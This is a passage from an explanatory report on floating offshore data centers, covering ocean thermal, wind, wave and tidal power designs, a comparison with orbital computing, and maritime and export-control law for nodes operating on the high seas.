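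The method, ocean thermal energy conversion (OTEC), resembles a steam engine that uses ammonia instead of water. Ammonia boils at about −33 °C at atmospheric pressure, so warm seawater can boil it even under higher pressure. The vapor drives a turbine. Cold water from about 1,000 meters down then condenses the ammonia for reuse.

Physics limits how much of the heat any such engine can turn into work:

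maximum efficiency = 1 − cold temperature ÷ hot temperature

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Surface water at 25 °C is 298 kelvins, and deep water at 5 °C is 278. The limit is 1 − 278 ÷ 298, or about 7 percent.

A real plant is much less efficient, because the ammonia must be colder than the warm water to absorb heat and warmer than the cold water to release it. With a 4 °C gap at each end, the engine works between 21 °C and 9 °C, which lowers the limit to 4 percent. Turbine losses and the power for the pumps could reduce the useful output to about 2.5 percent.

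At that rate, a plant would have to take in 100 megawatts of heat to deliver 2.5 megawatts. If the warm water cooled by 3 °C in the plant, the plant would need more than 8 tonnes of it every second, and about as much cold water. Moving the cold water at 2 meters a second would require a pipe about 2.3 meters wide. The heat is free, but Drogue has to hang a kilometer of that pipe from a ship that rolls and pitches.

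Drogue also plans to cool its servers with the warm water before the water heats the ammonia. This is a reasonable way to cool them, but it adds almost nothing to the power output, because the chips' 2.5 megawatts of heat would warm the water by less than 0.1 °C.

OTEC's great advantage is steady power. The temperature difference lasts day and night, so the plant needs no large battery for calm weather. But OTEC works only in warm, deep water. At 45 degrees south, where the surface is around 10 °C, its theoretical maximum efficiency falls below 2 percent, so Drogue and Panthalassa would work in different parts of the ocean. Tropical waves are usually smaller, which would make repairs easier, although much of the tropics has cyclones.

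The idea of generating power from ocean heat is more than 140 years old, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Drogue's $20M Bet That Ocean Heat Can Power Floating Data Centers* (2026), which notes that Drogue has disclosed no targets for cost or net output. Net output matters because the pumps can use most of what the turbine generates. In 1979, a barge off Hawaii called Mini-OTEC generated about 50 kilowatts and used more than half of it to run itself. In its fundraising memorandum, Drogue says a few plants on land have run for more than ten years at around 150 kilowatts each. Drogue's 2.5-megawatt prototype would be about 17 times as powerful as one of those plants. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety standards for ships, has given the design preliminary approval.

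### Wind platforms, wave rafts and tidal turbines

Aikido Technologies, a San Francisco company, would build data halls into the steel base of a floating wind turbine. Data Center Frontier reports that each platform would have a turbine of 15 to 18 megawatts, batteries, and three data halls with a total of 10 to 12 megawatts of computing. Aikido planned to launch a 100-kilowatt test unit in Norway in 2026 and a commercial platform off Britain in 2028. Konvoy reports that the company is also looking at floating wind sites whose original projects have stalled.

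The turbine is too small to power that many chips by itself. At a good offshore site, a turbine averages about half its maximum output, which would be 7.5 to 9 megawatts here. Batteries can store energy for calm hours, but they can't make up for a year-round shortage, so Aikido would have to leave some chips idle or bring in power from elsewhere. Running 11 megawatts of computing through a day without wind would also take 264 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost about $37 million at IRENA's 2025 average price.

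The closest rival to Panthalassa's design is Blue Core, a proposed floating unit from Mocean Energy of Edinburgh that would run servers on wave and solar power and send the results by satellite. Its wave machine has two hulls joined by a hinge, and their movement drives the generator directly. Mocean has tested only a 10-kilowatt version at sea but wants each unit to produce 500 kilowatts, with batteries for calm, overcast spells.

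Solar power would help only a little, mainly in summer, when waves are weakest. In the North Sea, 500 square meters of panels would average about 11 kilowatts over the year and perhaps 25 in June. Waves carry 500 kilowatts across 11 meters of crest in the 3-meter reference sea, but across 55 meters in a summer sea like Oregon's. Mocean will therefore need much larger panels, big batteries or servers that can slow down. Running 500 kilowatts of servers for half a day takes 6 megawatt-hours of storage, which costs about $840,000.

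Young (2026) reports in *Mocean Energy raises £5m to put AI data centres out to sea* that the company was still seeking the £5 million in July. It planned a North Sea pilot in 2028, full deployment from 2030 and up to 6 gigawatts by 2040. By November, its chief executive, Cameron McNatt, was aiming for 1 gigawatt within five years and 10 within a decade, according to TechSpot. One gigawatt would take 2,000 nodes. If full deployment starts in 2030, Mocean would have to install nearly three nodes a day to meet the five-year target, which is not credible for a company of its present size.

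Ocean Power Technologies of New Jersey is at an earlier stage. Offshore Engineer's *OPT, Stratum Join Forces on Renewable-Powered Offshore Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company signed a nonbinding letter of intent with Stratum Holdings in October to explore offshore data centers powered by renewable energy. Ocean Power's buoys combine wave, wind and solar power.

DeepGreen Holdings of Massachusetts would use tides instead. It has applied for federal permits to study seabed data centers off Eastport, Maine, and in Alaska's Cook Inlet. A tidal turbine works like a wind turbine in a slower but much denser fluid. The power in the current is

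power = ½ × water density × turbine area × speed³

In a current of 2.5 meters a second, a turbine 10 meters across that captures 40 percent of the current's power generates about 250 kilowatts. At half that speed, it generates only about 31 kilowatts. Tides reverse about every six hours, so the current runs below half its peak speed for roughly two hours in every six. A battery can cover those two hours but not neap tides, the weak tides that come every two weeks and last several days. If neap tides cut the peak speed to 60 percent of its usual level, the power falls to 22 percent. But operators can predict these weak periods years ahead and schedule flexible computing around them, which they can't do with wave power. Fast tidal channels are rare, though, so DeepGreen has far fewer sites to choose from than Panthalassa.

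### Data centers in port

Several Asian companies propose data centers on moored ships or barges. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, one of the world's largest shipping companies, has two such projects. In March 2026 it agreed with the Japanese technology company Hitachi to study converting second-hand ships into data centers, with operation possible from 2027, according to Data Center Frontier. It also has an agreement with Karpowership, which owns floating power stations. A data ship could draw power from the shore or from a power ship next to it. Using a power ship would avoid the wait for a grid connection, but Karpowership's fleet burns fuel, so the power would not be clean like Panthalassa's.

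Konvoy reports that Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has won certification for a 50-megawatt floating data center design. A single vessel would have as much capacity as 250 Ocean-4 nodes. The certification means that a ship-safety body accepts the design, but it doesn't show that anyone has ordered one.

Keppel, a Singaporean infrastructure company, proposed in 2020 to float data center modules near the shore at Loyang, in the east of the city. Seawater would cool the modules, and Keppel considered powering them with natural gas. The design was attractive mostly because it saved land, which is scarce in Singapore. The country also paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 until 2022.

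In the Yokohama trial, NYK, the city and three other partners are testing the data center's resistance to salt and vibration. Solar panels and batteries on the platform provide the power, so the partners can also practice managing a small renewable supply. The trial began on 25 March 2026 at Osanbashi Pier and should last until about March 2027.

Konvoy says Nautilus Data Technologies has run a commercial data center on a barge in port at Stockton, California, since 2021. The barge has an ordinary power supply and is much less ambitious than Panthalassa's scheme, but technicians can walk aboard.

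### The comparison with orbit

Rogelberg contrasts Thiel's choice of the sea with Alphabet's interest in data centers in space, and investors often compare the two. A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, so it needs less energy storage than a wave machine. To supply 200 kilowatts, it would need about 590 square meters of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiation, which makes Konvoy's description of space as free cooling misleading. At 45 °C, shedding 200 kilowatts would take about 190 square meters of panels radiating from both sides, while a node could do it through 67 square meters of hull. The sea's clearest advantage is cheaper deployment. A 5-tonne satellite, a rough guess for 120 chips with their panels and radiators, would cost $15 million to launch at $3,000 a kilogram, while towing a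 node 500 miles would cost well under $1 million. A node can also return to shore for repairs and new chips, which is rarely practical for a satellite. The delay is similar for both, because a node's traffic already passes through satellites, and the extra trip between satellite and sea takes only a few milliseconds.

### What each design avoids and takes on

Konvoy expects floating data centers near shore to succeed because AI chips become outdated every two or three years and technicians can easily replace them there. This is a good argument against sealed pods on the seabed. It also counts against Panthalassa, whose nodes would keep the same chips for three to five years. But a vessel in port mainly avoids the need for land and fresh water. It would release its heat into sheltered water, and if it takes power from the shore, it still has to wait for a grid connection. Young reports that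 60 gigawatts of data center capacity is waiting to join Britain's transmission network, about 30 times what is connected now.

HiCloud does without most of the cooling equipment and nearly all the land that a conventional data center needs, but it requires seabed cables and heavy offshore construction, and it still relies on the grid when the wind drops. Aikido could bring its own wind power to a site without a grid connection, but its chips would sit idle in calm weather unless it had a very large battery. DeepGreen would get the most predictable power, but crews would have to repair its machines in some of the fastest currents on the coast. Drogue would get the steadiest power, but it would first have to build an ocean thermal plant much larger than any now running, with a kilometer of pipe hanging beneath it.

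Of these designs, Panthalassa's and Mocean's avoid the most constraints, since they need no grid connection, cable or fresh water and have no neighbors. But both companies have to make weak waves, limited satellite bandwidth and long repair trips tolerable to customers. Mocean's design also has a hinge that wears, which Panthalassa's pump doesn't need.

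## Which laws apply to computers on the high seas

A node on the high seas is outside every country's territory but still subject to law. The country that registers it has authority over it there, and its owner's home country can give the owner orders wherever the node floats. Panthalassa is based in Oregon and has its factory in Washington state, so American law will probably matter most.

### The zones of the sea

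The main rules come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which divides the ocean by distance from shore. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, the coastal country has nearly the same authority as on land, though foreign ships may pass through. In its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), up to 200 nautical miles out, foreign ships may sail freely, but the coastal country alone controls the resources. Under the convention, these resources explicitly include energy from water, currents and winds, as Hutchins (2021) points out in *Crafting an International Legal Framework for Renewable Energy on the High Seas*. A company therefore needs consent to generate wave power in another country's EEZ. The high seas lie beyond the EEZs, and all countries may sail, fish, lay cables and build installations there, provided they act peacefully and with due regard for others.

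Two hundred nautical miles is 230 ordinary miles, so a node "hundreds of miles" from shore could be in an EEZ or on the high seas. France, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand also have EEZs around small islands they own in the Southern Ocean, and a node with broken steering could drift into one of these zones.

Even a working node has to cross an EEZ to reach port, which takes nearly eight days at 30 miles a day. If its chips kept running, the coastal country could argue that the node was producing energy there without consent. Using the waves only for propulsion should be safe, since sailing ships take energy from the wind and this isn't considered energy production. Panthalassa could pause the chips during the crossing or get consent from the country whose port it uses.

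According to Duke Law (2026), 171 states have ratified the convention. The United States has not, although it accepts most of the rules as customary law, which binds countries through general practice. States that have ratified must accept binding decisions from international courts or tribunals, but another government could not use that procedure against the United States in a dispute over a node.

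### Ship or installation

The convention has separate rules for ships and installations but defines neither. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, compared several maritime treaties and found no single definition of a ship. Nearly all of the treaties imply, however, that a ship can move on water. Halog and Margat also report that most legal scholars count uncrewed and autonomous vessels as ships.

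By that test a node is probably a ship, because it propels and steers itself and isn't fastened to the seabed. Hutchins suggests that floating energy devices may be ships while they navigate but become installations once they are permanently anchored or connected to a power grid, and a node is never either. However, a node travels mainly to reach its operating area, then spends years there generating electricity, as a power station does.

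American courts would start from a federal statute that defines a vessel as a craft that people use, or could use, for transportation on water. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the Supreme Court decided that a floating home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water. The home could not steer or propel itself. A node can do both and carries computers, so it is more likely to qualify as a vessel, but the outcome is uncertain because transportation is not its purpose.

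The answer has several practical consequences:

| Question | If a node is a ship | If it is an installation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority on the high seas? | The country that registers it | The country that deploys it |
| Can it cross a foreign EEZ? | Yes, but it can't produce energy there without consent | Uncertain without consent |
| Can it have a safety zone? | No special zone | Up to 500 meters in an EEZ |
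| Is robbery by another ship's crew piracy? | Yes, on the high seas | Probably not |

The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, has exclusive authority over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions, and must supervise its safety. Hutchins warns that many flag states do this badly. Some offer "flags of convenience", which combine cheap registration with loose rules and weak enforcement.

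Panthalassa's choice of flag would also affect who could inspect its control room. Halog and Margat argue that a flag state's authority over a ship does not automatically extend to the people steering it from another country. If Panthalassa registered its nodes in Panama and steered them from Oregon, Panamanian inspectors would need American permission to enter the control room. Registering the nodes in the United States would avoid the problem.

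If Panthalassa's nodes are installations, a coastal state might also claim control over them. Hutchins describes a minority argument that coastal states have exclusive control over energy installations even on the nearby high seas, but rejects it because the convention gives all states the freedom to build there. Panthalassa would have less reason to worry about this dispute if its nodes were ships.

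### Testing the "no permits" claim

The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Ocean-3 needs no permits because it has no tether or anchor. This is broadly right about the permits that slow other ocean energy projects. US law on the continental shelf applies to devices attached to the seabed, even temporarily, and developers must lease space there for wind and wave farms. DeepGreen, which wants to put its data centers on the seabed, has applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for a preliminary permit, according to TechSpot's *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home* (2026). No international body licenses wave power on the high seas, which Hutchins considers a serious gap.

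The claim is weaker closer to shore. Hutchins notes that Congress gave the federal government authority in 2005 over wave energy on the US continental shelf. In 2003, the energy commission had confirmed that a planned group of wave buoys in Makah Bay, Washington, needed a license. Those buoys would have had anchors and a cable to shore, so it is unclear whether the same rules cover a drifting machine that uses the power it generates. Federal water pollution rules exempt many discharges from ships, but not those from a vessel working as an energy facility. A node that released cooling water near the US coast might therefore need a discharge permit.

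Panthalassa will also need to register its nodes somewhere. The US Coast Guard registers vessels of at least 5 net tons that belong to American citizens or companies. A company qualifies only if its chief executive and chairman are US citizens and noncitizens make up at most a small share of its board. Federal law requires this registration for fishing and for trade between US ports, so a node might not need it. But McDonough Monroy, a maritime law researcher at Ghent University, notes that any country may be able to enforce its laws against a ship with no nationality.

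Panthalassa's nodes may not need Coast Guard inspection. MarineLink reports that floating data centers tethered to shore are not Coast Guard-inspected vessels if they carry no passengers. A node has no tether, but federal law also exempts uncrewed seagoing barges that carry no hazardous cargo. A node resembles such a barge, except that it can steer. Insurers may still want an independent check. *Offshore Data Centers* describes the certification that the American Bureau of Shipping offers for floating data centers, which covers their ability to hold position. A node's satellite antenna needs government approval, but Panthalassa can probably rely on SpaceX's 2022 authorization from the Federal Communications Commission to serve antennas on moving ships.

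Most international safety rules assume that a ship has a crew. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, so a node would need cameras, microphones and someone on land to respond. SOLAS, the main safety treaty, generally exempts ships without mechanical propulsion and cargo ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which is a measure of enclosed volume. A spherical float alone would measure about 70 if it were 8 meters across, about 470 at 15 meters and about 4,000 at 30 meters. The largest nodes would therefore exceed the size limit, but regulators might still exempt them by deciding that wave propulsion isn't mechanical.

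The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and a mandatory one from 2032. Even the mandatory code may not cover nodes, because they carry no cargo in the usual sense.

### Environmental reviews

When Hutchins wrote in 2021, the high seas had no general system for assessing the environmental effects of energy projects. Governments adopted a treaty on high-seas biodiversity in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026. A member country must screen a planned activity under its control if the effects may be more than minor or temporary, or if they are poorly understood. If the activity could cause substantial pollution or significant harm, the country must fully assess it. The country itself then decides whether to allow the activity.

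One node would probably do little harm, but the effects of offshore computing on marine life are still poorly understood. A country bound by the treaty would therefore have good reason to screen even a small fleet. Thousands of nodes would need closer study of whale collisions, noise and any poison in their paint.

The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it, so the treaty would not require an environmental assessment of a US-registered fleet. US environmental reviews generally apply to federal agency decisions, so a project that needs no federal permit may not need a review. Panama has ratified the treaty, so registering the fleet there could bring a stricter environmental review than registering it in the United States.

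Some US rules apply without a permit. Federal law prohibits Americans from harming endangered species or marine mammals on the high seas, with limited exceptions. The United States has also joined the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, which requires advance assessments of many activities south of 60°S. Panthalassa's patent suggests a route around Antarctica at that latitude, and a node that strayed south of it would enter the protocol's area.

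The claim that no permit is needed is therefore reasonable for a US-registered node on most of the high seas, but too broad for coastal waters, another country's EEZ, or a fleet registered in a country bound by the biodiversity treaty.

### Reaching a computer through its companies

Governments usually claim authority over a data center because it stands on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines another basis, nationality, which allows a country to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The paper calls a data center's operator a "jurisdictional hook" because a government can use its authority over the operator to reach computers in another country.

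To estimate how often this could happen, the researchers collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, which they used as a proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, which accounted for 5 percent of the value.

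The 48 percent is a rough estimate. Data collection ended in 2024, and many projects had published little about their finances. The researchers found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total, so the American share could be considerably higher. They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

At sea, the US claim could be stronger than it is over many American data centers abroad. A US-run center in Malaysia must also obey Malaysian law, which may conflict with orders from Washington. A US-registered node on the high seas has no host country. Governments could also put pressure on the other companies it depends on:

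| Company | What its government could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Node operator | Keep records, cut off a customer or bring a node home | It could sell the nodes abroad |
| Chip seller | Refuse sales to certain buyers | Chips already on board keep working |
| Satellite company | Disconnect a node | A foreign network might replace it |
| AI developer | Test models and protect users' data | Anyone can run an open-weight model |

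For open-weight models, the operator would be the most useful company to regulate, because it knows its customers and can switch off the chips.

### Export controls, AI rules and personal data

US export rules treat shipment out of the country as an export, so taking advanced AI chips to sea on a node is probably an export too. Whether the exporter needs a license depends largely on the destination and the buyer. Since October 2023, the restrictions have also covered buyers with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the chips go elsewhere. Panthalassa probably wouldn't need a license to operate its own nodes on the high seas. It probably would need one to sell a node with restricted chips to a Chinese company, even if the node stayed far from China. Installing new chips at a port in Chile or New Zealand would count as an export to that country.

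The rules are less clear about customers who use the chips by satellite. Someone who rents computing time never receives a chip, and members of Congress have proposed extending the controls to remote access. The same loophole exists for data centers on land.

Many AI rules apply to the company that develops or sells a model, wherever its computers are. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market and some foreign companies whose systems produce results for use there. Moving its computers to the high seas would not exempt a developer from the Act.

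The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, similarly applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they process the data elsewhere. Sending personal data out of the EU requires a legal basis. The EU can approve a country as a safe destination, but the high seas have no government to assess. A customer would therefore probably treat the data as going to the node's operator in the United States and rely on a contract or an EU-US arrangement.

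Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Storing data on a node would therefore not keep it from American investigators.

### The Del Complex proposal

On 31 October 2023, Del Complex, an art project by Sterling Crispin that posed as a technology company, announced floating AI data centers beyond the reach of regulators. It said the barges would operate as sovereign nations and each carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TweakTown's *This AI platform floats in the ocean as 'sovereign nation state'*. Several news sites and legal commentators treated the plan as real, but there is no evidence that anyone built a barge.

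The engineering was also implausible. The plan mentioned solar panels, but 10,000 H100 chips and their servers would draw about 13 megawatts. Supplying that much power around the clock in a sunny part of the ocean would take roughly 30 hectares of panels, about 40 soccer fields, plus batteries for the night.

McDonough Monroy treated Del Complex's proposal as real and concluded that it would fail legally. The Law of the Sea convention does not allow anyone to claim sovereignty over the high seas, and governments have refused to recognize similar claims. No country recognizes Sealand, the best-known example, a former British sea fort whose occupants declared it independent in 1967. Del Complex's barges would be subject to the law of the country where they were registered, and without registration they would risk being stateless, with less legal protection than ordinary ships.

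Sealand also hosted HavenCo, a company that tried to put computers beyond regulation. HavenCo began selling server space in 2000 but attracted few customers, fell out with Sealand's rulers and closed in 2008. Its servers needed internet connections through other countries, just as Panthalassa's nodes will need satellites and ground stations.

### Would mobile computing weaken oversight?

Writing about data centers in space makes the clearest case for concern. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns of "Legal Ghost Ships", computers "beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena". A court on Earth can't seize a server in orbit, and JURIST argues that the country responsible for launching it has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy laws.

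Some of this applies at sea. To count the chips on a node or check its hardware, an inspector would have to board it in waves that keep mechanics away for most of the year, or wait up to five years for it to return to shore. An owner could also sell nodes to a company in a permissive country and change their flag. The US government would have few ways to intervene if fleets used foreign chips and satellites.

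An American court can order Panthalassa's managers to produce records or shut down a node, whether or not anyone can board it. The company has known investors and a factory, and it depends on SpaceX for its connection. Its nodes move at about 1 knot, too slow to outrun a ship sent to retrieve them.

The risk is smaller still because nodes are poorly suited to training leading AI models. A company trying to avoid regulation could more easily build a data center in a permissive country, where it could train large models and have technicians repair the equipment. Oversight of Panthalassa's own fleet therefore seems manageable. The risk would grow if other companies copied the design and registered their fleets in countries that did not supervise them.

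### Theft, salvage and seizure

If a node counts as a ship, thieves who arrive on another private ship and steal the node's chips on the high seas commit piracy, and any country's navy could arrest them. If the node counts as an installation, the theft probably isn't piracy, because piracy law covers attacks on ships. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, an international tribunal found that a 2013 Greenpeace protest at a Russian oil platform could not be piracy because the fixed platform was not a ship.

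American criminal law also applies to many crimes on vessels that belong to US companies, even if they are not registered there. Catching thieves would be harder than charging them, because few ships patrol the Southern Ocean and the nearest could be days away.

A passing crew might also tow away a node that looked abandoned. Under salvage law, people who rescue a vessel from danger can claim a reward but do not become its owners. An Ocean-4 node with new chips could be worth about $6.5 million, so a 10 percent reward would be $650,000. The 1989 international salvage convention denies payment to rescuers who ignore an owner's reasonable and explicit refusal of help. Panthalassa could paint a warning against towing and a contact number on the hull, but refusing help might not be reasonable if the node had lost power and endangered other ships.

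A foreign navy would be harder to deter. In December 2016 a Chinese warship took a US Navy underwater research drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later after American protests. In 2022 Iranian forces briefly seized two US Navy sail drones in the Red Sea, saying the drones endangered shipping. All three drones were legally immune from foreign seizure because they were government property, a protection a private node would not have. A navy would still have no right to take a properly registered node on the high seas without a recognized reason, but Panthalassa would depend on its flag state to get the node back, and by then someone might have copied the models on board.
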